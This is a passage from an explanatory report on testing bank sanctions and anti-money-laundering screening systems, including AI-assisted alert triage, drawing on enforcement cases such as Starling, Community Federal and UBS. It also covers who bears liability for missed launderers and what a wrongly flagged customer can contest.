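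However, if the bank reviews only 100 clear alerts and finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate for that group is 3%, so about 2,800 of the 95,000 closures could still be wrong. The purely random sample gave a much lower limit. The bank should therefore keep a random sample of 300 for the clear group and add the 200 doubtful alerts, because it may be wrong about which alerts are doubtful.

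### Below the threshold

The bank doesn't see closed alerts, and it also doesn't see most customers, because they never raise an alert. Below-the-line testing is compliance staff's term for a review of cases that scored just under the threshold. Sardine, which sells fraud-detection software, describes it as a search for cases that should have raised an alert.

The bank can sort customers into bands by score, investigate a random sample from each band, and multiply up. With the earlier formula for customer risk, in which an enhanced review starts at 50 points, the results might look like this:

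| Score | Customers | Reviewed | Suspicious | Estimate for the whole band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–49 | 5,000 | 200 | 12 | 300 |
| 30–39 | 15,000 | 200 | 4 | 300 |
| 20–29 | 40,000 | 200 | 1 | 200 |

The share of suspicious customers falls as the score falls, so the score measures risk to some extent. But 500 of the estimated 800 misses are in the two lower bands, because those bands contain many more people. Petrenko, with 38.8 points, is in the middle band, so a bank that tested only the customers just under the line would not have opened his file. The estimate for the lowest band is based on one case, and the true number could be anywhere from about 5 to 1,100.

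Name matching has the same difficulty. If a bank normally uses a threshold of 85 and also tests matches scoring between 75 and 84, it will find the Alexander Petrenko on the sanctions list, whose name scores 83.3 against Oleksandr. But it will miss the sanctioned man who opened an account at Halifax, because his passport name scored 62.7.

American examiners run such tests themselves, above and below the line, according to BankersOnline's *Standards for effective AML transaction testing* (2019). Regulators have taken action against institutions that let staffing levels determine the results. Bank of America ran the tests for years and ignored the results.

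### Planted names and Starling Bank

A bank can test the search by feeding in made-up customers who should raise an alert. This is much quicker than looking for unknown criminals, because the bank already knows which customers the search should find. It could copy names from the sanctions list, some exactly and some with the changes that occur in passports, and count how many raise an alert.

Starling, a British app-based bank, had no record of ever checking the customers and alerts its system cleared. In January 2023 its compliance staff noticed that customer screening had raised no sanctions alerts about individuals since 1 July 2022. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) traces this to a wrong setting that dated from July 2017. The system compared individual customers only with listed people who had UK citizenship or residency, who made up 39 of the 3,088 people listed.

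Reviewers of alerts could not have caught this, because the system raised no alerts on the other 3,049 people. Almost any test of the system would have exposed the fault. If the bank had planted one name chosen at random from the list, the chance of finding it would have been 98.7%. A monthly count of alerts would also have helped, but Starling kept no figures on alert volumes. When Starling corrected the setting and rescreened its 3.5 million active customers in February 2023, it got about 48,000 alerts, or one for every 73 customers. At least one person on the sanctions list opened an account between December 2019 and November 2023.

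The FCA had already told Starling in March 2021 that the bank was screening customers only against listed people known to live in the UK or have links to it, although its own policy was to screen much more widely. Starling accepted the risk that a sanctioned person might move to Britain without the authorities noticing, and gave little reason for doing so. So some people at the bank apparently knew roughly what the system did long before anyone measured how little of the list it covered. The FCA fined Starling almost £29 million in September 2024, partly because the bank had also opened more than 54,000 accounts for higher-risk customers after agreeing not to.

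Supervisors can also plant names through a thematic review, in which a regulator has every firm run the same test names through its screening system and compares the results (AML Analytics, *Thematic Review*). AML Analytics, which sells these tests, builds them from public sanctions lists and says it has tested more than 1,700 systems at over 1,000 regulated firms (AML Analytics, 2025). A common test is useful because a bank that tests alone can't tell whether catching 90% of altered names is good or poor.

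Planted cases can test auto-closure too, if there are enough of them. The language models in Huyut's study cleared roughly 2% of the listed people whose alerts they judged. A model with that error rate would make no errors on 100 planted alerts 13% of the time, but on 300 alerts only 0.2% of the time.

This method tests only the cases people think to plant. If all the test names are Russian, the test won't reveal a problem with Arabic ones. A supplier that knows the test can also tune its product to pass. The Wolfsberg Group recommends regular testing supported by metrics, but points out that screening can never detect every sanctions risk because there are so many ways to change a text without changing its meaning.

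### What the police already know

Police requests give a bank a list of suspects that it didn't choose. For each customer named, the bank can check whether its system had already flagged that person. If investigators ask about 40 customers in a year and the system had flagged 10 of them beforehand, it caught 25% of the people on this list. The bank can then find out why the system missed the other 30. Perhaps 18 never triggered an alert and 12 triggered one that the software closed, and these two problems need different fixes.

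Only alerts from before the inquiry should count. Otherwise, a bank that raises a customer's risk rating when it receives a subpoena, as Bank of America did, will find that its system rated nearly all police suspects as high-risk.

The 25% figure is a rough guide at best. Some suspects are innocent, and the police may catch careless launderers more easily than careful ones, in which case the bank's real record is worse than it looks. The police may also have started with the bank's own reports, which would make the system look better. But even a handful of these cases can be useful, because they involve real customers rather than examples the bank invented for a test.

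### Running old cases again

A test result applies to the version of the system that was tested. A system that uses a language model can change when the supplier changes the model, someone at the bank rewords the prompt, or a search engine starts returning different pages. A single validation may therefore not be enough for such systems, according to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the law firm Steptoe's summary of new guidance for American bank examiners.

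A bank can check an update to its screening system by running the old and new versions on a fixed set of past cases with known answers and examining every case where the decision changed. The bank could miss new errors if it compared only the totals. If both versions miss 20 of 1,000 listed people, they may not miss the same 20, so the new version may clear people the old one would have caught.

Running the old version twice before comparing it with the new one helps, because AI agents don't always repeat their answers. An agent that is 95% consistent will change about 50 of 1,000 answers between runs without any update, so 60 changes after an update would not be unusual. The bank should still check which answers changed, since a few new misses among listed people matter more than a few dozen changed judgements about harmless ones.

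When a sanctions list changes, the bank needs a different kind of rerun, which compares all its existing customers with the new entries. Starling used to do this every 14 days, a habit left over from when it was smaller, and later switched to daily checks. The bank also needs to revisit old clearances. For example, an analyst might have cleared Petrenko last year because his name differed from a list entry, and this year the authorities add "Oleksandr" to that entry. If the system suppresses the match because of the earlier clearance, the new information has no effect. Starling's regulator lists among the bank's repairs a change to the alert system, meant to stop list updates from causing it to miss matches it had raised before.

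### The alerts Community Federal closed

Community Federal Savings Bank in New York is the clearest recent case of auto-closure going wrong. American Banker's *Sponsor bank for Wise, Crypto.com told to fix AML program* reports that the bank is small, with about $866 million in assets at the end of 2025, but provides US dollar accounts for the money-transfer company Wise and issues a prepaid card for Crypto.com. It had greatly expanded its payment processing since 2020, including payments involving foreign financial institutions.

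According to the OCC's *Consent Order*, signed on 24 April 2026, the bank had not adequately adjusted the criteria and thresholds of its alerting system to this riskier business. The automated triage system that sorted the alerts had "several deficiencies in its logic, data, and methodology", so it closed alerts that it should have escalated. The OCC adds that the system closed "a very high percentage of all ingested alerts".

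The OCC gives no figure for that percentage. A high percentage doesn't by itself prove a fault, because most alerts at most banks are false. If 95% of them are harmless, a perfect system would close 95%. The OCC objected because some of the closed alerts deserved a review. It doesn't say how many, but a sample of 300 closed alerts would very probably have exposed the problem unless errors were rare. If 2% of the closures were wrong, the chance of finding at least one wrong closure in the sample would have been 99.8%.

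The bank's internal auditor missed the weaknesses in the programme, and did not include some high-risk areas in the audit or test them effectively. The bank also broke the rule that lets American investigators ask banks to search their records for named suspects. A bank that doesn't run those searches properly loses one of the few outside checks on its system.

The OCC does not say whether the triage system used machine learning, and faulty "logic" could mean either a badly written rule or a badly trained model. The case also concerns alerts about transactions, not names. It is good evidence that a bank can automate the closing of alerts and fail to notice that the results are wrong, but it doesn't show whether AI makes this more likely.

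Community Federal neither admitted nor denied the findings. The order imposes no fine. The bank told American Banker that it had invested heavily in its systems since mid-2024 and that the repairs were well under way.

### The look-back

The OCC also ordered Community Federal to hire an independent consultant for a look-back. The consultant must determine whether the bank should file reports on previously unreported activity and whether the reports it did file were accurate. The OCC must approve the consultant and the review's method, scope and timetable before the review begins, and it can extend the review if the results are bad. American Banker expects the review to cover transactions whose alerts the system closed automatically.

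The consultant's final report must list the customers, accounts and transactions that need further investigation, and every suspicious activity report the bank should file or correct. It must also list the cases where the bank rejected the consultant's advice, with the bank's reasons. This last requirement is sensible because a bank that has just paid for a look-back has little desire to find more failures, and the list shows the OCC where it and the consultant disagreed.

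Look-backs are slow and expensive. Starling had been screening payments with a tool designed to screen customers, so in May 2023 it began to recheck nearly 4 million payments going back to 2017. The review produced 795,712 alerts, about one for every five payments. It took until September 2024 and uncovered potential sanctions breaches, which the bank reported. If each alert took five minutes, the review would have needed about 66,000 hours, or 41 analysts working for a year. By comparison, rechecking 300 alerts at half an hour each takes 150 hours.

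A look-back will probably wrongly clear the same people again if the bank runs old transactions through the same thresholds or has the same language model judge them. The reviewers need corrected settings and, ideally, a random sample of the cases the corrected system still doesn't flag.

### What the European Banking Authority counted

Community Federal and Starling could be exceptions. The best-known figure on how common such failures are comes from a European Banking Authority (EBA) press release, *A careless use of innovative compliance products can lead to money laundering* (2025). It states that over half of the serious compliance failures in the EBA's database involved the improper use of RegTech, technology that helps firms comply with regulations. The term covers simple name matching as well as AI.

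The full report, the EBA's *Opinion of the European Banking Authority on money laundering and terrorist financing* (2025), is worded more carefully. In 2023 and 2024, national supervisors identified 277 weaknesses linked to RegTech, spread over more than half of the institutions they had reported to the EBA for material weaknesses. "More than half" here refers to institutions, whereas the press release counts failures, and one institution can have several.

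Neither version gives the rate at which RegTech fails, because the database contains only institutions that were already in trouble. If supervisors reported 200 institutions and found RegTech problems at 110 of them, the EBA's figure would be 55% whether 2,000 institutions used the technology or only 400. But the problems would affect 5.5% of users in the first case and 27.5% in the second. The figure also can't show that firms would do better without the technology, because when nearly every bank screens names by computer, most serious screening failures will involve a computer.

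The figure does suggest that supervisors often find fault with how firms use these tools, and the EBA's survey of 52 supervisory authorities gives some of the reasons. A third saw significant risks from firms that introduced tools without adequate testing, couldn't explain them or couldn't demonstrate that they worked, and 36% said that institutions lacked the necessary skills in-house. However, 29% had come across good practice.

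### When many banks buy the same tool

About 32% of the authorities in the EBA's survey regarded concentration, where many institutions depend on a few RegTech products, as a significant risk. If ten banks use the same product with the same settings, all ten may accept a criminal because the product misses one spelling of his name. If the banks used different software, another bank might still detect him.

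Concentration also weakens the checks described above. A bank might buy a second tool to recheck the alerts its first one closed. If each tool misses one in 20 listed people and their errors are independent, together they would miss one in 400. If both make the same errors, they still miss one in 20. The bank may not know which is true, because many suppliers build their products on another company's language model. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* calls such companies fourth-party providers and notes that the bank may have no contract with them and no view of what they do.

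In routine examinations, the OCC and the Federal Reserve have begun asking banks where they use AI in areas such as know-your-customer checks and sanctions screening, and how they oversee their suppliers and subcontractors, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. Meanwhile, the agencies have proposed looser guidance on suppliers in general. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* reports that the agencies think the 2023 version discouraged banks from working with newer companies. If more banks worked with them, reliance on a few suppliers might fall, but a bank that matched its checks to its own view of the risk could test a new supplier too little.

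### Model-risk guidance and what it leaves out

Banks have long had guidance on checking the statistical models they rely on. In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* on 17 April 2026. It replaced the 2011 version and a separate 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering work.

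Under the guidance, a bank should generally validate a model before first using it. Validation includes checking whether the design, assumptions and data make sense, and comparing the model's results with what happened, which the agencies call outcomes analysis. The bank should then monitor the model as customers, products and data change. People with enough expertise, independence and standing to force a change should challenge the model. The same principles apply to a model from an outside supplier, even if the supplier keeps the code and data secret.

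Outcomes analysis is the hard part in customer screening because the bank doesn't learn what happened with the people it cleared. It can produce the missing outcomes by reviewing random samples, testing below the threshold and planting test cases.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider both new and quickly changing. It also excludes fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. In Petrenko's file, it would cover a statistical model of his customer risk, but not the language model used to read the news about him or the rule that compared his birth date with the list. It would probably not cover the name search either. The agencies still expect banks to choose suitable controls for anything the guidance excludes.

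The guidance isn't binding either. The agencies won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. They consider it most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, a threshold about 35 times the size of Community Federal. It may also apply to a smaller bank that uses unusually many models or unusually complex ones. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

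On 4 November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework that helps examiners assess generative and agentic AI. It lists sanctions screening and transaction monitoring among the areas where such systems could cause a bank to break existing rules. According to the National Law Review, examiners may look at how a bank tests these systems, whether someone independent challenges them, and whether the most autonomous or fast-changing ones need more frequent audits. They may also ask whether reviewers have time to intervene. State regulators had published their own framework in September, according to Steptoe.

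The OCC's framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves. But banks have always had to report suspicious activity, whichever system closes the alert. The OCC relied on that duty, among others, in its order against Community Federal, and didn't have to decide whether the triage system was a model.

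## Who answers when a cleared customer proves to be a criminal

Suppose the bank gave Oleksandr Petrenko an ordinary check and opened his account. Three years later, prosecutors charge him with laundering bribes. They allege that the buyer paid 2.4 million euros for a property worth 1.5 million, and that the extra 900,000 was a late reward for contracts his brother had arranged as deputy health minister.

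Supervisors look at how the bank decided to accept the customer, given what it knew or should have known at the time. Neither the charge nor a conviction would settle whether the bank broke the law, because a bank can accept a launderer despite careful checks, or an honest importer without them.

### What investigators would ask

Investigators would probably start with the information the system received. The search had found the local report on the procurement inquiry, but averaging it with nine neutral pages left Petrenko's total at 38.8, below the threshold of 50.

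They would then look for what was missing. The contract, the land register and the bank statement all showed a price of 2.4 million euros, but nobody compared it with the prices of similar properties nearby.

Several people could have intervened, including the analyst who approved the account and the employee who looked after Petrenko and knew him best. For each, it matters whether they could see the newspaper report, had time to read it, and had the authority to order an enhanced check.

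Someone also chose the threshold of 50 and decided to average the page scores. The bank can defend those choices if it tested them on past cases, but it will have more trouble if it accepted the software's default settings without asking how they were chosen.

The bank is in the most danger if it already knew that its screening missed suspicious customers. In the earlier example of testing below the threshold, four of the 200 customers reviewed with scores between 30 and 39 were suspicious. If the bank had that result before it accepted Petrenko and changed nothing, it can hardly call his case bad luck. Bank of America kept its threshold for years after its own tests showed that it was missing reports. UBS Financial Services also knew about gaps in its monitoring, because a regulator had already fined it for them.

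### UBS Financial Services

In December 2018 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services, the Swiss bank's American brokerage firm, $14.5 million, partly because its automated monitoring did not capture who was sending or receiving foreign-currency wires, or in which country. The firm said it expected a new system by mid-2019. Within weeks, its senior executives knew the system would be late, but the firm didn't tell FinCEN. The system arrived in March 2021 and had serious gaps until 2023.

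In the meantime, the firm monitored one type of account with a report that staff assembled by hand from four systems. In one run, nearly half the records had no valid account number. A coding error in the spreadsheet understated wire values for about two years, so hundreds of transactions raised no alert. The report sometimes picked up wires from other types of account, which nobody was monitoring properly. Investigators closed those alerts as "generated in error" without asking who was monitoring the accounts.

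The new system failed instead because the firm had connected it to an incomplete data feed. In a one-month sample, more than 5% of foreign-currency wires never reached it, so a better model would have missed them too. About another 12% lacked information about the other party. Some wires were missing because a payments team had changed their label from "FX RECEIVED" to "FX RCVD". Monthly reports on the model's performance showed no problem because no group at UBS was responsible for tracing the data back to its source.

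Over four years, the firm failed to properly monitor more than 61,500 wires worth over $10.5 billion. The UK's Metro Bank also lost data on the way to its monitoring system. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Automating Financial Crime Compliance*, the bank left over 60 million transactions unmonitored and paid a £16.7 million fine.

UBS staff also made poor decisions about customers. One customer was a Cypriot investment company whose owner had received $40 million from his brother, a Russian oligarch. Staff found articles linking the brother to money laundering, but concluded in an internal memo that there was "no formal negative news" about him. A periodic search on another oligarch returned more than 150 articles, and staff read only the first 25. His financial adviser recommended ignoring reports of a money-laundering scheme, and colleagues accepted this without scrutiny.

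The customer most like Petrenko was a retired American consultant whom the firm rated low-risk in 2021. He had earned income from a project linked to a Russian oligarch under US sanctions, and his connection to the oligarch had been public since 2018. UBS noticed the connection shortly before prosecutors indicted him for sanctions violations in March 2022.

A language model could have read all 150 articles in minutes and might well have found the consultant's connection. But it wouldn't have helped with the Cypriot company, because UBS staff had already found the articles and explained them away.

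FinCEN imposed a new $125 million penalty on UBS Financial Services on 3 August 2026. It was the largest ever for a broker-dealer under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US anti-money-laundering law. According to Miller & Chevalier's *FinCEN Imposes $125 Million Civil Penalty Against UBSFS* (2026), FinCEN credits $48 million of the penalty for payments to three other regulators and may waive up to $15 million for the cost of repairs. The firm admitted the violations. The order finds that management knew about the delays but penalizes no individual.

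### An unlucky miss or a breach

Anti-money-laundering law generally requires firms to have reasonable controls, not to catch every criminal. FinCEN accepts that no institution can detect and report every illicit transaction, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026).

Suppose two banks both accepted Petrenko with 38.8 points. At the first, the analyst read the newspaper report, learned that investigators had questioned Petrenko only as a losing bidder, confirmed this in the tender records and wrote down why it didn't change the decision. At the second, nobody opened the report, even though an internal test had already shown that averaging hid such articles. Both banks accepted a launderer, but only the second clearly broke its duty.

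Barclays is a real example of the second kind. It opened a client money account for the fund manager WealthTek. Prosecutors later charged WealthTek's principal partner with fraud and money laundering. The UK regulator said "one simple check" of its public register would have shown that WealthTek wasn't authorised to hold client money (Nazir, *FCA fines Barclays £42m over anti-money laundering failings linked to WealthTek*). Barclays was at fault for skipping the check, and would have been even if the partner had turned out to be honest.

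American penalties also make systemic failures far more expensive than single missed reports. The UBS order lists a maximum penalty of $286,184 for wilfully failing to report a transaction, whatever the transaction's size. Wilfully failing to maintain a proper anti-money-laundering programme can cost $71,545 a day, which would come to about $117 million over the 1,642 days the order covers.

A bank that uses AI for monitoring must still investigate alerts. In 2022 the online bank Bunq won a court case against the Dutch central bank's ban on its use of AI for monitoring. In August 2025 the central bank fined Bunq 2.6 million euros, partly for failing to investigate alerts adequately. Bunq has reportedly objected to the fine.

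### Sanctions without fault

Sanctions law can be much harsher. Since June 2022, the UK has been able to fine a firm for a sanctions breach even if the firm had no reason to suspect one. The US also applies strict liability to civil sanctions penalties. But the European Union's main asset-freeze regulation on Russia does not hold people liable if they did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaking it.

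The case of an Irish subsidiary of Apple shows how much difference this makes. The subsidiary paid app developers from a British bank account, and one of them was Okko, a Russian streaming service. On 29 June 2022 the UK sanctioned Okko's owner. The subsidiary had ordered one payment to Okko three weeks before the sanctions, and it ordered another the day after them. The two payments totalled £635,618.75.

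OFSI found that the company did not intend a breach, know of one or have cause to suspect one, but still fined it £390,000. The company had also made two larger payments in April, worth £1.16 million, to Okko and another business that a sanctioned Russian bank had owned. OFSI did not treat those as breaches because they came before strict liability took effect.

Fault still affects the size of the fine. OFSI treated the lack of suspicion as a mitigating factor, and it doesn't necessarily expect automated screening to stop a payment on the day a name is added to the list. But the second payment went out a month later, when several news articles about Okko's new owner were available. The company's data suppliers hadn't flagged the articles, and the company hadn't asked Russian developers who owned them.

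If Petrenko were on a sanctions list, a British bank could be liable even if its screening was excellent. Since he is only an alleged launderer, the bank's liability depends on whether its checks were reasonable.

### The American rule that may change the test

In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a rule that would make it harder to punish a bank for isolated failures. According to FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026), a bank that has designed a proper programme would generally face enforcement only for a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out. Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026) quotes the proposal as ruling out "regulatory second-guessing" of a firm's reasonable decisions about resources and risks.

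The change probably wouldn't have helped UBS, even if the protection had covered brokerage firms as well as banks. Mondaq's *FinCEN Proposes Fundamental Reform Of AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) lists circumstances that would still count as material failures, including data problems that seriously impair a programme and controls that repeatedly fail for lack of resources. But an American bank that had missed only Petrenko, because of a formula that seemed sensible and that no test had cast doubt on, would have a stronger defence than it has now.

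FinCEN also wants to encourage AI. When deciding whether to act against a bank, its director would consider whether the bank uses innovative tools, such as AI, that demonstrate the effectiveness of its programme. This could earn the bank leniency but not immunity, and the bank would need to do some testing to show that its AI is effective. It is slightly worrying, then, that FinCEN also says it shares the industry's concerns about applying model-risk principles, which include such testing, to these programmes.

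Comments on the rule closed on 9 June. It was still a proposal in late August, according to BDO (2026), and there was no sign of a final version by early December. A separate proposal of 17 November would let firms get information about a company's owners from third parties if the company certifies that the information is accurate, as Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026) explains. Comments on this proposal are open until 19 January 2027. Apple's subsidiary had relied mainly on self-certification and outside ownership data, neither of which revealed who owned Okko.

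### What outsourcing can shift

A bank that uses an outside supplier to screen customers keeps the duty to screen them. The European Union's anti-money-laundering regulation makes the firm fully liable for what its contractors do or fail to do. British regulations allow a firm to use an outside provider only if the firm remains liable. In the United States, FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026) notes that responsibility for the programme must stay with people in the country whom regulators can supervise. A foreign software supplier can do some of the work but can't take over that responsibility.

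Deutsche Bank's London branch processed the Okko payments for Apple's subsidiary. Its screening provider had no record of Okko's new owner, so no alert appeared. OFSI fined the branch £165,000, according to Conventus Law's *OFSI's latest enforcement actions emphasise the importance of effective due diligence*. OFSI accepted that the bank had no general duty to check its customer's customers, but criticised it for not finding out how Apple's subsidiary checked them.

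The same principle applies within a corporate group. Lloyds ran compliance for its subsidiary Bank of Scotland, which had opened the account for the sanctioned man with the transliterated name. OFSI fined Bank of Scotland and treated Lloyds' conduct as the subsidiary's own, counting the faults in Lloyds' training against it and giving it credit for Lloyds' reporting of the breach.

It makes sense to hold the bank liable, because it decides whether to open Petrenko's account and can see his transactions afterwards. If liability moved to the supplier, a bank could buy a cheap tool and stop worrying about what it missed. The supplier might also be unable to pay the fine.

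A contract can shift some of the cost to the supplier by requiring it to compensate the bank for faulty software. The supplier can also promise to allow tests with planted names, announce model changes in advance and keep records for an inquiry. These promises are worth having, but suppliers often cap the compensation. If the cap is one year's fees of 300,000 euros and the bank is fined 10 million, the bank pays at least 9.7 million itself.

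Courts may also refuse to let a firm pass on a penalty. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal stopped the supermarket chain Safeway from recovering a competition fine from its directors and employees. It is less clear whether a court would also block recovery of a sanctions fine that requires no fault.

The company that made the underlying language model is even further from the decision. It usually has a contract with the software supplier, not the bank, and it didn't choose the bank's threshold. The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document them for companies that build on them, but it doesn't make them responsible for finding launderers. The EU's new product liability directive covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates people for harm such as injury or damaged property, not banks for fines. No supervisor seems to have penalised a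 model's maker for a launderer a bank missed.

### The people inside the bank

Managers are liable mainly for how they run their part of the bank. The former chief executive of Sonali Bank UK, Mohammad Ataur Rahman Prodhan, received a public censure for not taking reasonable steps against "a culture of non-compliance" among staff, according to MoneyAge's *FCA issues final notice to former bank CEO for money laundering failings*. He had also failed to manage the bank's money laundering reporting function.

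At EagleBank in the United States, the chief executive and the chief credit officer repeatedly overruled compliance staff who wanted to close the accounts of favoured clients involved in cheque fraud. In June 2026, the bank agreed to pay about $9.7 million to avoid prosecution. The former chief executive had to pay $521,000 in related cases, but those concerned insider lending and the management of outside suppliers.

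In Britain, the equivalent of a compliance officer for these purposes is the money laundering reporting officer, who needs the regulator's approval and is personally accountable, according to FF News. The closest case to holding an individual accountable for a threshold comes from the United States, where FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, a former chief operational risk officer of U.S. Bank, $450,000 in 2020. The bank had capped the number of alerts its monitoring software could raise, and his subordinates had warned him about the cap.

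The reviewer who approved Petrenko has less power but can still be liable. In the UK, anyone in a regulated business can commit a crime by not reporting money laundering that they know about, suspect or have reasonable grounds to suspect. Employees have a defence if they had no suspicion and their employer had not given them the required training. A reviewer who never received the newspaper report would also face little legal risk, since the report could not have given them grounds for suspicion.

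This table gives the main legal basis for each party's liability.

| Party | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | Anti-money-laundering regulation; EU sanctions, unless it had no reasonable cause to suspect | Money Laundering Regulations; strict liability for sanctions | Bank Secrecy Act, mainly for wilful breaches; strict civil liability for sanctions |
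| Board and senior managers | Penalties for managers responsible under national law | Duty to take reasonable steps in the areas they run | Bank Secrecy Act, if they acted wilfully |
| Compliance officer | Penalties under national law, if responsible for the breach | The same reasonable-steps duty, and the crime of failing to report | Bank Secrecy Act, if wilful |
| Reviewer | Penalties under national law, if responsible for the breach | Regulator's conduct rules, and the crime of failing to report | Bank Secrecy Act, if wilful |
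| Software vendor | Contract with the bank | Contract with the bank | Contract with the bank; regulators can examine some suppliers |
| Model's maker | AI Act's documentation duties; contract with the vendor | Contract with the vendor | Contract with the vendor |

Under American law, reckless disregard counts as "wilful" for individuals as well as firms. A compliance officer who ignored repeated test failures could meet that standard without wanting to help a launderer.

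### Scapegoat or excuse

People disagree about how much blame the reviewer should take. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people with little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails. The analyst on Petrenko's file could easily be one of them. If software produced a finished file every two minutes and put "38.8, ordinary check" at the top, the analyst had no real chance to find the problem. Firing the analyst would leave the formula and the workload in place.

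The opposite worry is that everyone will blame the software. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), along with the related problem that no one feels responsible for a system many people contributed to. The analyst can say she relied on the score, the manager that he relied on the supplier, and the supplier that the bank chose the settings. At UBS, blaming the monitoring system would excuse the staff who read only 25 articles.

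Both worries are justified, but in different cases. An analyst who had the procurement report and an hour to read it should answer for ignoring it. If the report was on page 40 of a file that the analyst had two minutes to approve, the manager who set the analyst's quota should answer instead. The firm is liable to its supervisory authority whichever employee is responsible.

The dispute therefore often depends on records that a bank may not have kept. A signature shows that somebody approved Petrenko, but not what was on the screen at the time.

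### Records that would settle it

The bank would need to keep at least these records, and most of them have to date from the day of the decision:

| Record | What it could show in Petrenko's case |
|---|---|
| Model version, prompt and settings | Which system produced the score, and whether the supplier had changed it |
| Inputs | Whether the price and his brother's former office reached the system |
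| Searches and sources retrieved, including failures | Whether the procurement report was among the ten pages |
| Output and the reasons it gave | That the report scored 90 and the average was 9 |
| What the reviewer opened, and for how long | Whether the analyst read the report |
| Changes and overrides | Whether anyone raised or lowered his rating |
| Reviewer's reasons | Why the analyst thought the report didn't matter |
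| Threshold approvals and test results | Who chose 50, and what the bank knew about misses below it |

Saving the software's output is more reliable than running the software again later. An AI agent may give a different answer the second time, and the supplier may have replaced the model by the time prosecutors charge Petrenko. The newspaper may also have removed its article, so the bank should save a copy as well as the web address.

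Time records can mislead, because an analyst can leave a file open during lunch, and one who knows the trade may need only five minutes to review it. But if a team approved 200 files in a day at two minutes each, the records would at least show that nobody read the contracts.

Writing down reasons can also become a routine in which staff document why they dismissed a risk without assessing it. FinCEN warned against such "papering" over risks when it announced the UBS penalty. The memo about "no formal negative news" gave a reason, but it helped FinCEN's case more than the firm's. A language model could produce thousands of better-written memos of the same kind. The bank should therefore record whether the analyst or the software wrote the reason, and what evidence the analyst had opened first.

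A bank needs to keep these records for a long time because a criminal case may begin years after it accepted the customer. European Union law generally requires banks to keep customer records for five years after the relationship ends. The UBS order requires the firm to keep certain documents for six years, according to American Banker's *Fincen fines UBS $125M for money laundering recidivism*. Test results and threshold approvals don't belong to any one customer's file, so a bank could delete them much earlier unless it sets a separate retention rule.

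Delay can also protect the people responsible. In March 2026 the UK regulator banned Kasim Garipoglu from financial services after finding, among other things, that he had staff take a compulsory anti-money-laundering test for him. But it couldn't fine him because too much time had passed since he was an approved person, as Mishcon de Reya's *FCA prohibits Kasim Garipoglu for lack of honesty and integrity* (2026) explains.

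## What a wrongly flagged customer can find out and contest

The records that show why a bank accepted a launderer can also show why it turned away an honest customer. Suppose Oleksandr Petrenko has done nothing wrong but shares his name with someone on a sanctions list who was born one day after him. A level-2 analyst could clear him quickly, but the team has a backlog, and the bank refuses every applicant whose match is still open after 30 days. Petrenko gets a letter saying the bank is unable to offer him an account.

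### What a refusal costs him

Without the account, Petrenko may not be able to pay suppliers or take payments from hospitals. It would be worse if the bank closed an account he already used, because his payments for rent, wages and direct debits would all fail in the same week.

A customer who is wrongly refused will try another bank, which may well use the same list and software. Suppose each of five banks wrongly refuses one in ten people whose names closely resemble a listed name. The chance that all five refuse such a person is one in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but one in ten if they all use the same tool in the same way.

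Banks can also share their suspicions with each other. In June 2026 FinCEN clarified when American firms may warn each other about suspected fraud without risking liability. Gibson Dunn explains that suspicion is enough, so firms needn't identify any proceeds, and they may share information about attempted as well as completed transactions. This helps against fraudsters who move stolen money within minutes, but a second bank could easily mistake the first bank's unresolved suspicion for new evidence. The European Union's anti-money-laundering regulation also lets firms share information in partnerships, but a firm must assess what it receives before acting on it.

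Refusing Petrenko can be the cheapest option for the bank even if he is almost certainly innocent. Suppose his account would earn the bank 5,000 euros, there is a 1% chance that he is the listed man, and a sanctions breach would cost a million euros. The expected loss from accepting him is 10,000 euros, twice what the account would earn. An analyst could remove nearly all of that risk for perhaps 60 euros, but the bank also saves that money by refusing him.

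British banks closed about 343,000 accounts in 2021–22, compared with about 45,000 in 2016–17, according to figures the Financial Conduct Authority released under freedom of information law. These totals don't show how many closures were mistakes, and some of the customers were surely criminals. Some groups are affected more than others. The European Banking Authority's 2022 review of the problem listed asylum seekers from high-risk countries and non-profit organisations among those affected. In a 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network, about two-thirds of American non-profits working abroad reported trouble with banks, mostly delayed transfers and extra paperwork rather than closures. False name matches probably most often affect people whose names are common on sanctions lists or have several spellings in Latin letters, as many Russian and Arabic names do, but banks rarely publish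 figures on this.

### From a data request to a complaint

Petrenko can start by asking the bank for a copy of his personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. The bank normally has a month to reply. The copy should show that the software linked him to a listed person, unless national law allows the bank to withhold this to protect an investigation.

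He can then ask the bank to correct mistakes. This would solve the problem if an employee had mistyped his birth date, but his details and the listed man's are correct, and only the link between them is wrong. Information that a firm generates about someone also counts as personal data, so he can ask the bank to correct the record of the match. The bank might reply that "possible match" accurately describes what the software found. Petrenko should then ask it to add his passport number and place of birth to the record, with a note that they differ from the listed man's. This may help him more than deletion, because the same alert could come back the next time the bank screens him.

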